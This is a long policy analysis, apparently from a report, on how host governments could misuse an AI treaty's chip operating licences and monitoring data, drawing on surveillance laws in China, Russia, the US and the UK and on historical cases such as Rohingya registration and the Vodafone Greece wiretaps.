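10,000 chips × 24 hours × 14 days = 3.36 million chip-hours

If the authority delayed licences for 10,000 chips by two weeks, the company would lose about $10 million in rent at $3 an hour per chip. The chips would also lose about $3 million in value while idle, assuming they cost about $310 million at 2025 prices and last four years. Under the RAND version, the chips would keep running at 1% of their speed, so 10,000 of them would do the work of 100. Customers with websites or hospitals to run would move to a competitor, and some wouldn't come back. Because the authority would not have refused the licences, the company might have no decision to appeal.

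If every renewal came late, the damage would be worse:

share of time running = licence length ÷ (licence length + delay)

With 30-day licences and a two-week delay at each renewal, the company's chips would run for 30 days out of every 44, or 68% of the time. The same delay causes proportionally more downtime when licences are shorter. On seven-day licences, a two-day delay at each renewal would leave the chips idle 22% of the time. An official could therefore damage a company by moving it to weekly renewals "for closer supervision", even while processing its applications as quickly as before.

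The authority could stall a large training run by withholding only a few hundred licences, because the chips in a run have to wait for one another. The run would stay stalled until engineers rearranged the work. Since each licence names a particular chip, an authority with telemetry or workload logs could withhold the licences whose absence would do the most harm.

An authority could also apply pressure less openly, through licence conditions. In Petrie's firmware scheme, a licence application could ask about the owner, the location and the purpose of the work. An authority could also ask for a list of customers, then hint that it would renew the licence faster if the company dropped one of them. The company would probably drop a small newspaper to save a $10 million renewal, and the newspaper would never learn why. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that auditors could require evidence of compliance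 before a chip gets its next licence. This is a sensible way to enforce a treaty, but it would let an authority delay a company's licences by singling it out for audits.

More precise licences would let a government punish firms more selectively. Petrie suggests that later versions of his security blocks might permit only particular models or approved types of work. A government with the signing key could then leave a company's accounting software running while blocking a model that answered questions about a banned political party.

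### Access already used as leverage

Governments and suppliers already use access to chips and contracts to influence companies, although none of the following cases involved switching off a chip.

In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing had approved purchases of the more powerful H200 by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, while other companies waited for approval. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. They suggest that the authorities were already deciding, company by company, who could buy foreign chips. They are not evidence that China was punishing critics, because its apparent aim was to build up its own chip industry.

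Suppliers can set conditions too. Nvidia requires its partners to provide 51% of their services to non-Chinese clients, and this influences whom a cloud company in Malaysia accepts as a customer. The company can refuse to comply and keep using the chips it has, but it risks losing its place in the queue for new ones.

The American case is closest to punishment. In February 2026 the US Defense Department wanted permission to use Anthropic's AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with military contractors.

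On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. Both rulings were preliminary. Throughout the dispute, the company could keep running its models for private customers.

In all three cases, the pressure affected future purchases or contracts, and machines already in place kept working. A licence would extend that pressure to equipment a company had bought years earlier. The cases make it plausible that a government would use such a tool selectively, but they don't establish how often.

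### Fixed rules and automatic renewal

Aarne and Petrie distinguish a ruleset from discretionary enforcement. Under a ruleset, every chip enforces the same conditions automatically, for example by blocking the training of any model above a set size unless the model passes a safety test. Under discretionary enforcement, an authority can decide to restrict a particular user's chips. An operating licence is discretionary if an official decides each renewal, but it could come close to a ruleset if software renewed it as soon as the owner met published conditions.

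The conditions for renewing a licence might be that the chip is at its declared site and that the operator has filed its reports, since these facts leave little room for favoritism. A condition such as "no unresolved concerns" would be much easier to abuse, because an official could raise a concern the day before a licence expired. The software that checks the conditions should therefore run outside the national authority's control. If an audit is late, the software should treat the delay as the auditor's failure and still renew the company's licence.

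A chip can't check for everything a treaty might forbid. Aarne and Petrie point out that finding a weakness in a computer system involves the same computation whether the user wants to repair the system or attack it, so some cases would probably still need human judgment. General rules can also be written with one target in mind. Aarne and Petrie warn that a controlling group of states could slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by one country. A host state with power over the rules could do the same to a domestic company with unusual hardware.

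Longer licences would also help. If a licence lasted 90 days and the owner could renew after 30, an unfair delay would have to last two months before any chip stopped. But 10,000 chips can reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, and ten times that limit in 30, so a verifier that relied on withholding renewals to stop a forbidden run would want licences that lasted only a day or two. Such short licences would expose honest firms most to delay, so it would be better to have the chip enforce the training limit directly and keep long licences as a protection against theft.

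Aarne and Petrie also propose a baseline ruleset, comparable to a bill of rights, that would always allow small clusters to run and might permanently allow some approved work, such as using models known to be safe. This would protect a university laboratory or a newsroom with its own server, but would give less protection to the company with 10,000 chips. They expect the ruleset to be very difficult to build into early versions.

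### Whose signatures a chip should need

Another remedy is to divide the signing power among several states. Whether this protects a company depends on how many signatures a chip needs:

refusals that stop a chip = number of signers − signatures required + 1

The table assumes three possible signers, one of which is the host state.

| Signatures required | Refusals that stop a chip | Can the host alone stop a firm? | Can the host alone license a secret project? |
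|---|---|---|---|
| One | Three | No | Yes |
| Two | Two | No | No |
| Three | One | Yes | No |

Aarne and Petrie suggest making a licence from any one of several major states sufficient, so that a company's chips would stop only if all of those states refused. But the host could also license chips for its own forbidden project, so the treaty would need some other way to detect that project. Requiring every state to sign would prevent this, but it would let the host shut down any company by withholding its own signature. Adding more foreign signatures to a licence that still needs the host's would not protect the company.

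Requiring two of three signatures solves both problems in theory. To use this rule, an agreement between only the United States and China would need a third signer that neither country controlled. Petrie proposed a similar rule in 2024, requiring signatures from perhaps two-thirds of the approved regulators, mainly to limit the damage if someone stole a key.

China might well reject this arrangement, because the United States and the third signer could together stop every licensed chip in China. Washington would have the same objection about chips in the United States. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a veto over changes to a ruleset for a similar reason. A veto over a new restriction can protect companies, because the old rules stay in force when states disagree, but a veto over licences exposes them, because a chip stops when a signature is missing. A ruleset that expires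 every three months can work like such a licence. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let one state, or a majority, extend the old rules when the states can't agree on new ones.

A host could also stop the chips by cutting their connection, even after two foreign states had agreed to sign a licence, because Petrie's security blocks send out fresh random numbers and accept only licences that match them. He recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. These measures would help if a cable broke, but police could still stop the courier or order the company not to install a foreign licence.

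A government with power over the chipmaker might also be able to change who issues the licences, because in the firmware design the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, which the chipmaker signs. Petrie's later design fixes the keys permanently in the circuit. That would prevent such a change, but it would also leave the same authority issuing licences if a government that respected the courts was replaced by one that didn't.

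### Appeals

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends judicial review, public reporting and clear legal limits on officials' powers. The value of judicial review would depend heavily on its speed. In the Anthropic dispute, the first court order came about four weeks after the government announced its measures, which is fast for a court. The cloud company's two-week delay would have ended by then, and a judge might have found nothing left to decide.

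The chips would therefore have to keep running during an appeal. The treaty could require the authority to give written reasons before a licence expired and to issue temporary renewals until a court or tribunal had ruled. The authority would have to prove its case, except perhaps when a chip was missing or a forbidden training run was under way. A firm that won should also be able to recover its losses, since otherwise a ministry could wrongly cost it $10 million without compensating it.

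These rights depend on a court whose orders the government will obey. Without such a court, a company would have to appeal to the treaty's foreign signatories, and its own government could treat that as disloyalty.

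## Laws that let a host state demand the data

A government that wants a company's monitoring data can order the company to hand it over, which is more direct than delaying its licences. China, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom all have laws that allow this. Lawmakers wrote them with phone calls, email and cloud storage in mind, so we have to infer from their wording and past cases how they would apply to a power meter's log.

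### Three duties in Chinese law

Chinese law could keep a treaty's data in the country, open it to domestic agencies and delay its delivery to a foreign verifier.

China's Cybersecurity Law, whose latest amendments took effect on 1 January 2026, requires certain data to be kept in the country, a rule called data localization. Under article 39 (formerly article 37), operators of "critical information infrastructure" must store in mainland China the personal information and important data they collect there, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They need a government security assessment before sending any of it abroad.

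This duty applies only to operators of critical infrastructure, and China's cabinet, the State Council, decides what counts as critical. The law lists sectors such as telecommunications, energy and finance, plus anything whose failure or data leaks could severely endanger national security. The largest AI data centers could plausibly qualify, especially once a treaty had made them a security matter. A small cloud company might not, although the Data Security Law requires the internet regulator to write separate export rules for important data held by other operators.

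Domestic agencies can obtain the stored data under several Chinese laws. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep their logs for at least six months and give technical support to police and state security investigations. Article 35 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2021) requires any organization to cooperate when those agencies need its data for national security or a criminal case. Officials must first complete "strict approval formalities", but the article doesn't mention a court. Article 41 of the *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023) also requires internet providers to assist espionage investigations.

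Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to an overseas judicial or law enforcement body unless the competent Chinese authorities approve. An AI treaty's verifier might be neither kind of body. The article also requires the authorities to handle foreign requests in line with China's treaties, so an AI treaty could approve the transfers in advance. If it didn't, a cautious operator would wait for permission before answering the verifier.

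The penalties give the operator another reason to wait for approval. A company that refuses a Chinese agency's request faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or about $7,400 to $74,000. If it discloses data to a foreign authority without approval and the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan, ten times the maximum for refusing, and the company can lose its business licence.

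Chinese law limits what officials may do with data. Under the Cybersecurity Law, departments that obtain information while protecting networks may use it only for that purpose, and the Data Security Law requires state bodies to stay within their duties and protect trade secrets. A national authority that passed a customer's file to a tax office might well break these rules. But a state security agency that demanded the same file for its own investigation would be acting within its duties. Officials who break the rules mostly face discipline from within the government, and the customer might never find out.

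### How far article 7 reaches

Foreign governments more often cite a different law, the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (2017). Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand that help. Anyone who obstructs them can be detained for up to 15 days. The current version dates from April 2018, according to China Justice Observer's *National Intelligence Law of China* (2018).

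Specialists disagree about what this obliges a private company to do. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a paper published by Canada's intelligence service, interprets the law as giving citizens a duty to cooperate. Murray Scot Tanner, an American analyst of Chinese security, argued in 2017 that the law had turned defensive duties into offensive ones. Lawyers at the Beijing firm Zhong Lun took the opposite view in a 2018 declaration for the telecoms company Huawei, telling American regulators that no Chinese law empowered the government to make Huawei plant back doors or eavesdropping devices in its equipment. Defenders of this view cite the words "in accordance with the law" and article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect people's rights.

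Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, replied that a close reading of statutes couldn't settle the question, because the Chinese government faces few legal constraints that a company could enforce. Jeremy Daum of Yale's China law center thinks article 7 is less sweeping than its reputation suggests, but also that the wording matters little when officials have other ways to apply pressure.

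The dispute makes little difference for a log that already exists, since article 35 of the Data Security Law covers it more plainly. It matters more if an agency wants something new, such as a copy of the secret key inside every meter that a Chinese factory makes. Zhong Lun's reading would let the factory refuse, but Clarke objects that it would have nowhere to appeal if the agency insisted.

### Apple's keys in Guizhou

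Localization can change who controls encrypted data, as Apple's experience in China shows. In February 2018 Apple transferred operation of iCloud, its online storage service, for customers in mainland China to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. Apple also moved the encryption keys to China. Reuters reported that Apple had previously kept the keys in the United States, so Chinese authorities seeking an account's contents had to use the American legal system. They made 176 requests between mid-2013 and mid-2017, and Apple gave them no contents.

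Apple said it would keep control of the keys and had built no back door. In 2021 the New York Times reported that the Guizhou company had become the legal owner of the customers' data, and that the keys were stored in the same data centers as the data. According to Apple, it supplied account contents in nine cases in the three years to mid-2020, and in none in the previous three.

Nine cases are few for a service with so many users, and the documents the Times obtained did not show the government taking data directly. Apple's count would also miss any access that bypassed the company. The case is good evidence that moving the keys removed a legal obstacle, but weak evidence of mass surveillance.

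A treaty's designers could keep a host state from reading monitoring data by having meters encrypt it for a verifier abroad. If a meter in China did this, Chinese law could require the encrypted log to stay in the country and an agency could demand it, but nobody there could read it. China would probably ask for its own key, to check what information about its data centers was going to foreigners. Once the operator or the national authority held that key, a domestic agency could demand it along with the log.

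### Russia's direct connection

In Russia, the Federal Security Service (FSB) may not need to ask the operator for data. Under a system called SORM, telecommunications companies must pay for and install equipment that connects their networks to the FSB, which can then intercept traffic from its own terminal. A 2023 law placed similar duties on hosting companies, which rent out servers.

Roman Zakharov, the editor of a publishing company in St Petersburg, challenged the system at the European Court of Human Rights. He couldn't prove that anyone had listened to his calls, but in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the Court ruled that he didn't have to, because the system was secret and could affect any phone user. Russian law required a judge's permission for an interception, but agents did not have to show that permission to the phone company. A ministry order also barred the equipment from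 keeping a record of interceptions, which would have left supervisors little evidence of unauthorized ones. The Court held unanimously that Russia had violated the right to private life.

The second case, *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), concerned a Russian law that required internet messaging services to store users' messages for six months and records of them for a year, and to give the FSB whatever it needed to decrypt them. In 2017 the FSB demanded this from Telegram for several users suspected of terrorism. Telegram said it couldn't comply for its end-to-end encrypted chats, in which only the users hold the keys, without weakening the encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, took the matter to the European Court of Human Rights. The Court held that the duty to decrypt such messages was disproportionate, for much the same reason Telegram had given.

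Neither judgment offers much protection inside Russia, which stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022. They are more useful as guidance for drafting a treaty. If all meters shared one decryption key, an order about one customer would expose every other customer's readings, which is the weakness Telegram described.

### The United States and section 702

American companies have a better chance of resisting, though some of the arguments take place in secret. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies order American communications and cloud companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the program for up to a year at a time but doesn't approve individual targets. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the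 warrant dispute* (2026). They may not target Americans or anyone in the United States, but they collect what Americans write to the targets, and the FBI can search those messages without a warrant. The FBI made 7,413 searches for Americans' data in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022.

In 2022 the surveillance court excused an unnamed company from a section 702 order to provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The New York Times later reported that the dispute concerned a data center used for cloud computing. Congress responded by widening the definition of the companies that must help when it extended section 702 in 2024. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Additional Procedures Regarding Certain Persons Outside the United States* now includes any service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be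 used" to transmit or store communications. It exempts businesses that are mainly hotels, homes, community facilities or restaurants, but not data centers.

Goitein (2026), a critic of the program at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the change reached a "dizzying range" of companies and organizations. The Justice Department promised in 2024 to use the new definition only for the type of provider in the court case. If that type was a data center, the promise would not protect the operators whom an AI treaty would monitor.

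Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but orders already issued stay in force until they expire, and companies that ignore them can still be held in contempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027. As of 18 November, Congress had not settled whether to renew the law through the annual defense bill. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but that companies might start refusing to comply if Congress waited.

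Yahoo challenged similar orders issued under an earlier law and lost on appeal in August 2008, but the public learned only years later that Yahoo was the company that had objected. One released copy of the ruling (Selya, 2008) includes Yahoo's name, while another has it blacked out.

American courts can sometimes demand data stored abroad. Microsoft refused to produce emails that it kept in Ireland, and in 2018, before the Supreme Court could decide the case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act. The law lets American courts order a cloud or communications company under their jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the server is. If such a company ran a data center in China, an American order could require it to produce a log that article 36 forbade it to send. The CLOUD Act allows some challenges based on foreign law, mainly for countries that have an agreement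 with Washington, such as the United Kingdom and Australia.

### The British notice to Apple

British law lets the government act before a company has any readable data to hand over. Under the Investigatory Powers Act, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to assist investigators. Officials still need a separate warrant or authorization to obtain a particular person's data. The company may not reveal the notice's existence without the Home Secretary's permission.

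In early 2025 newspapers reported that Apple had received a notice aimed at Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting that keeps the encryption keys on customers' devices. Apple withdrew the setting from British users that February. American officials said in August that the British government had agreed to drop its demand, but the Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new notice limited to British users. The government would neither confirm nor deny any of this.

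On 19 November 2026, the tribunal that hears British surveillance cases publicly confirmed that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (Alexander Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). It found that the government had not shown that confirming this would harm national security. The contents are still secret, and the tribunal has yet to consider whether the notice was lawful. It will probably hear that question in the first half of 2027, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* reports that some of the hearing may take place in closed session, which Apple couldn't attend and where it would have to rely on a lawyer's presence.

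A similar notice could require a company that supplied or serviced treaty meters to keep a way of reading them. Foreign engineers might discover this when they vetted the meters, but they could hardly rely on the supplier to warn them.

### A demand for one treaty log

Suppose a cloud company keeps a log for treaty inspectors, showing which account used each set of chips and when. The verifier abroad receives only daily totals. An environmental group rents twenty of the chips to analyze satellite pictures of illegal mines, and a domestic security agency wants the group's usage records and internet addresses.

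In China, the agency would ask the operator for the data, and the operator could be fined for refusing. If the request counted as intelligence work, the staff would also have to keep it secret. The operator could complain to a higher authority, but neither the Data Security Law nor the National Intelligence Law requires the agency to go to a judge first.

In Russia, the FSB could read the log through its own connection if the log crossed a network in readable form. The operator might then never receive a demand that it could refuse or report. If the log stayed on a disk inside the building, the FSB would probably have to approach the operator.

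In the United States, the law the government could use depends on who is in the environmental group. Section 702 could not be used to target Americans, so investigators would normally use criminal procedure: a subpoena for names and connection times, a court order for more detailed records, and a warrant for the contents of files. The operator could contest these, and could tell the customer unless a court order forbade it. If the group's members were foreigners abroad, an agency seeking foreign intelligence could use section 702 while orders remained in force. Section 702 would clearly cover their messages, but it is uncertain whether it would also cover a record of how busy twenty chips were.

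British investigators would also need a warrant or an authorization to get the records. The technical capability notice would matter only if the log was encrypted, because the notice could have required the operator to keep a way to decrypt it.

The verifier would see nothing unusual in any of the four countries, just as it would not notice that a meter reading had been copied. The table shows how the main powers differ, and its last column is an inference.

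| Power | Who receives the demand | May the operator refuse or tell anyone? | Does a court review it? | Would the verifier learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: data and intelligence laws | The operator | Refusal brings a fine; intelligence work is secret | Officials approve it; the laws don't mention a court | No |
| Russia: SORM | Possibly nobody | The operator may not know of the interception | A judge should approve it, but the operator needn't see the order | No |
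| United States: section 702 | A company with access to communications or the equipment that carries them | It can challenge the order in the surveillance court, but the order is secret | The court approves the yearly program, not each target | No |
| United States: criminal investigation | The operator | It can challenge the demand, and can tell others unless a court forbids it | A judge issues warrants and court orders, but usually sees a subpoena only if someone contests it | Perhaps, if there is no gag order |
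| United Kingdom: technical capability notice | The operator or equipment supplier | It can ask for a review but may not reveal the notice | A judicial commissioner approves it first; a tribunal can hear a challenge | Not from the company, unless the Home Secretary permits it |

A treaty could require the host state to tell the verifier about every demand for monitoring data. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can't use its domestic law to justify breaking such a promise. But the promise would bind the same government that is keeping the demand secret. An employee who warned the verifier would still face prosecution at home unless the host had first changed its secrecy laws to permit the warning. Storing a copy of the log with an international organization that has legal immunity would protect that copy, but not the one on the operator's disks.

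Intelligence agencies would probably object to reporting individual cases but might accept reporting yearly totals, which the United States already publishes for section 702. A sharp rise after the meters were installed would give the verifier a reason to ask questions, although the totals wouldn't show that the environmental group was among the customers.

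## When earlier monitoring and identity systems were turned on other targets

The best evidence of how governments might misuse an AI treaty's monitors comes from older systems. Five especially relevant cases are refugee registration in Bangladesh, airline passenger records, identity systems in Afghanistan, and wiretapping equipment in Greece and the United States. People repurposed these systems, or gained the means to, in three ways: officials who lawfully held data found a new use for it, a new government took it over, or intruders broke in.

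### Lawful recipients with a new purpose

More than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, fled to Bangladesh in 2017 during a crackdown by Myanmar's security forces. In June 2018 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the government of Bangladesh began jointly registering the refugees. They collected their fingerprints, iris scans, photographs and family details, and issued the "Smart Card" that refugees needed to get food and health care.

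Bangladesh lawfully received much of this data under an agreement with UNHCR, so, like the Chinese security bureau that asked Yahoo for Shi Tao's records, it didn't have to break into any system. It had another use for the data because it had agreed with Myanmar in November 2017 to vet refugees for return. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), by 2021 Bangladesh had sent the Myanmar government, which the refugees had fled, at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data for each person. The lists covered most of the refugees and, from 2019, included thumbprint images that UNHCR had collected.

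Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees. Myanmar had cleared 21 of them for return, and all 21 hid in other camps because they feared deportation. Bangladesh had not forced anyone back when the report appeared, and UNHCR said its monitoring had found no harm. But one man learned that Myanmar had also listed him as a suspected militant, and he feared that his clearance was a trap. In August 2026 Myanmar said it had confirmed 308,797 of 828,824 people on the lists as former residents and identified 4,241 as involved in terrorism, according to Reuters' *Myanmar confirms nearly 309,000 Rohingya in Bangladesh, says security issues delaying repatriation* (2026). It is unclear whether UNHCR's data contributed to those accusations.

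The safeguard in dispute is consent. All but one of the 24 refugees interviewed said that nobody had mentioned sharing data with Myanmar before collecting theirs. One found the box for sharing ticked "yes" on his receipt, which was in English, a language only three of the 24 could read. UNHCR replied in its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021) that staff had asked for this consent separately and confirmed it at least twice, and that families who refused got the same aid. Interviews with 24 people can't establish how UNHCR treated hundreds of thousands, but UNHCR acknowledged that it had not carried out the full data protection assessment its own policy required. Even on UNHCR's account, the refugees were asked for consent by an organization they depended on for help. A cloud customer who needs chips to stay in business would also find it hard to refuse.

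The passenger records case is closer in structure to an AI treaty, because an international body required governments to build domestic collection systems. Airlines record names, contact details, itineraries and payments to sell tickets and run flights. In December 2017 the UN Security Council, worried about fighters returning from Syria and Iraq, adopted Resolution 2396. The resolution requires every member state to develop the ability to collect and analyze passenger records and to share them with all its competent authorities. The UN's counter-terrorism office has since helped governments build these systems, partly by supplying software called goTravel.

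Governments order airlines to send passenger records to their border police and security services. The resolution limits the use of these records to terrorism and related travel, and requires respect for human rights. But the Council has never imposed a binding definition of terrorism, so a government that calls its critics terrorists can search the records for them. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, the UN's Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism until 2023, warned of this danger to activists, journalists and minorities. She also criticized the UN for helping governments that lacked adequate protections. The counter-terrorism office responds that it advises governments on human rights and privacy law, and that the software can restrict access to records and delete old ones.

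This is the weakest of the five cases as evidence of harm, because the criticism is mainly about risk. The system lacked an enforceable limit on what the records could be used for. In 2022 the European Union's highest court imposed one on EU members, restricting their use of passenger records to terrorism and serious crime linked to air travel. Travelers in many other countries have no court that could impose such a limit.

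### A change of government

Before the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, foreign donors had spent years helping the Afghan government identify its citizens and pay its employees. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* examined six of the resulting systems. They included a national identity card, an American military database with records of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan, and payroll files for soldiers, spies and judges. Some of the systems held iris scans, home addresses and the names of relatives.

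When the Taliban took over the ministries, they gained whatever data was still on the ministries' computers. Human Rights Watch heard that the Taliban had ordered a court administrator to hand over his password to a database of criminal cases, and had detained two senior employees of a company to make it keep one of the systems running. The company refused. A new government also takes over its predecessor's legal powers. The New Republic's *The Surveillance State That the U.S. Left Behind in Afghanistan* pointed out that the Taliban's telecommunications minister could order phone companies to list everyone who had ever called an American diplomatic office.

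The Taliban tried to use biometric data, but it is less certain how much they obtained. A former military commander said they held him for 12 days and scanned his irises with a type of device the US military used, but found no match. A judge said they searched for her at her mother's house, an address recorded only in the Supreme Court's payroll system. People who had reason to fear these systems went into hiding, tens of thousands of them according to Context's *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data*. The Taliban also killed former soldiers and police, but no one has established that they used the databases to find them.

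Some of the most sensitive data may have stayed out of reach. An MIT Technology Review investigation, summarized in Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan's highly detailed biometric databases*, found that most of the American military's records were on secure remote servers and that captured scanners gave only limited access. The investigation described the Afghan army and police payroll system as a bigger danger. But a former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff had lost access to that system a week before Kabul fell, and they believed the US government had removed its servers from the country.

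The systems had no dependable plan for deleting or locking the records if the government fell. Some Afghans had protected themselves by hiding their professions. Five of the six judges whom Human Rights Watch interviewed had not given their real profession when they applied for identity cards, and a former deputy commander had registered as a farmer. This kind of concealment would be much harder if operators verified customers' documents under a treaty.

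### Intruders

To tap a phone, Greek police take a court warrant to the phone company, whose switches (the computers that connect calls) then copy the conversation to a police line. Vodafone Greece got this copying function in early 2003, in a software update from Ericsson, which made its switches. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, describes how unknown intruders took control of the function in August 2004, during the preparations for the Athens Olympics. The intruders planted about 6,500 lines of code in Vodafone's switches, and this code copied the calls of about 100 phones and sent them to other cellphones.

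The targets included the Greek prime minister, several of his ministers, journalists, peace activists and members of civil rights groups. In January 2005, an update to the intruders' own code stopped some text messages from arriving, which led to the discovery of the intrusion. Ten years later, Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former US Embassy official, but no court is known to have established who was responsible.

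Ericsson also sold a program in which the phone company entered each warrant, so that an audit could compare the warrants with the running taps and find any tap without one. Vodafone had not bought it. The Greek decree on wiretapping procedures took effect on 10 March 2005, two years after the copying function arrived and on the day Vodafone's chief executive told the government about the intrusion. Investigators lost much of the evidence because Vodafone kept some logs for only five days and later destroyed its visitor books on schedule. Treaty designers who want monitoring data deleted quickly should therefore keep its access records much longer than the data itself.

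According to Spinellis, the security researcher Matt Blaze concluded from the case that wiretap functions built into a network are inviting targets. A 1994 law requires American phone companies to have such functions so that police can tap calls with a court order. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information covered by court-ordered police requests.

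The hacking group that security companies call Salt Typhoon got into at least nine American carriers and dozens elsewhere, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). It also breached several American companies' systems for handling wiretap requests. A foreign spy service could learn from such requests which of its own agents the FBI suspected. Officials quoted by Fortune (2024) thought the hackers wanted wide access to Americans' information, and the breaches don't establish that the wiretap systems were the hackers' way in or their main target.

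The Record reported in December 2024 that the people targeted included officials from both presidential campaigns. American agencies believed then that the hackers probably still had access. The following August, CISA (2025) and its partners issued an advisory describing related Chinese operations in several countries. CISA's announcement said the hackers had also reached transport, lodging and military networks. Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon's Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* reported that more than 80 countries were affected.

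Ordinary network security failed in these intrusions, and CISA's advice included fixing flaws that hackers were already known to exploit. Regulators have not settled who must enforce such precautions. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the 1994 wiretap law also required American carriers to protect the data. The privacy group EPIC (2025) defended the ruling that summer, but the commission withdrew it in November. Carriers must still provide a way to tap calls, but the ruling no longer requires them to secure it.

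### Comparing the cases with an AI treaty

The table matches each part of an AI treaty's monitoring with the route that seems most likely. The comparisons are inferences, and several parts could fit more than one route.

| Treaty component | Most similar case | Most likely route | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer registry | Rohingya registration | Lawful recipient with a new purpose | Many entries would be companies |
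| Chip registry and location checks | Passenger records | Lawful recipient with a new purpose | Chips are not people, though owners may be |
| Inspection reports and camera footage | Passenger records | Lawful recipient with a new purpose | They cover a few buildings, not the whole public |
| Files on researchers and interviews | Afghan payroll systems | Change of government | The first government might already misuse them |
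| Power readings, telemetry and workload logs held centrally | Salt Typhoon | Intruder | Without account numbers, they are hard to link to a person |
| Network taps | Vodafone Greece | Intruder, possibly from a host agency | A tap can be built to record only totals |
| Operating licences | None is close | Change of government | A licence controls machines, and the five systems held or copied information |

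Host-government capture will mostly involve data the government receives lawfully, because the treaty itself would give data to the national authority. Better encryption would have done little to protect the Rohingya, since Bangladesh was entitled to read the files. Part of the host state could also gain access without authorization. For example, a security service with no role in the treaty could secretly use a tap installed for the verifier. An audit like the one Vodafone lacked would help against this, if someone outside the host's control carried it out.

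A change of government is easy to neglect because the officials who negotiate a treaty can vouch only for themselves. The risk increases with the treaty's length:

chance of at least one abusive government = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)^(number of years)

If an abusive government had a 2% chance of coming to power each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance over 25 years would be about 40%. Equipment that is safe under the government that signed the treaty would therefore need a way to erase its records or stop working under a later one. The US Army still faces this problem with the biometric kits it began using in 2026. Biometric Update's *US Army's new battlefield biometrics system raises security, data retention questions* found no clear answer in procurement records on how the kits would protect data if an enemy captured them.

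### The limits of argument from precedent

These five cases are famous because something went wrong, or because a critic said it would. Phone companies in many countries have wiretap functions, and aid agencies register refugees worldwide, but nobody has counted such systems or measured what share of them officials or intruders have misused. The cases therefore show that each route is possible, but give no way to calculate how likely it is.

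Known cases can also understate misuse, because some of it goes undetected. The Greek taps might have continued for years if the intruders' update had worked. An official who copies a file he is legally allowed to open might leave even fewer signs.

Most of the older systems held information about named individuals, while much of the data a treaty needs concerns machines and buildings. The older cases are therefore good precedents for a customer registry or a file on researchers, but much weaker ones for a power meter that reports one daily total for a large data center.

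### Systems with no known misuse of this kind

Some international monitoring has run for decades without a well-known case of a host government using the data to persecute people. Under nuclear safeguards, states report their uranium and plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

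Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare factories that handle certain chemicals. They must usually declare a plant that makes more than 200 tonnes a year of ordinary organic chemicals, but they report its output only as a broad range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes.

Both systems have strict confidentiality rules, which may have helped prevent misuse. But the rules mainly keep the data from outsiders, and the host government collects the declarations itself. It would learn little from them that it could use against a critic, because it already knows where the chemical plants are from permits and tax records, and plutonium balances don't identify individuals. International monitoring has been misused elsewhere, however, as when foreign intelligence services exploited UN weapons inspections in Iraq.

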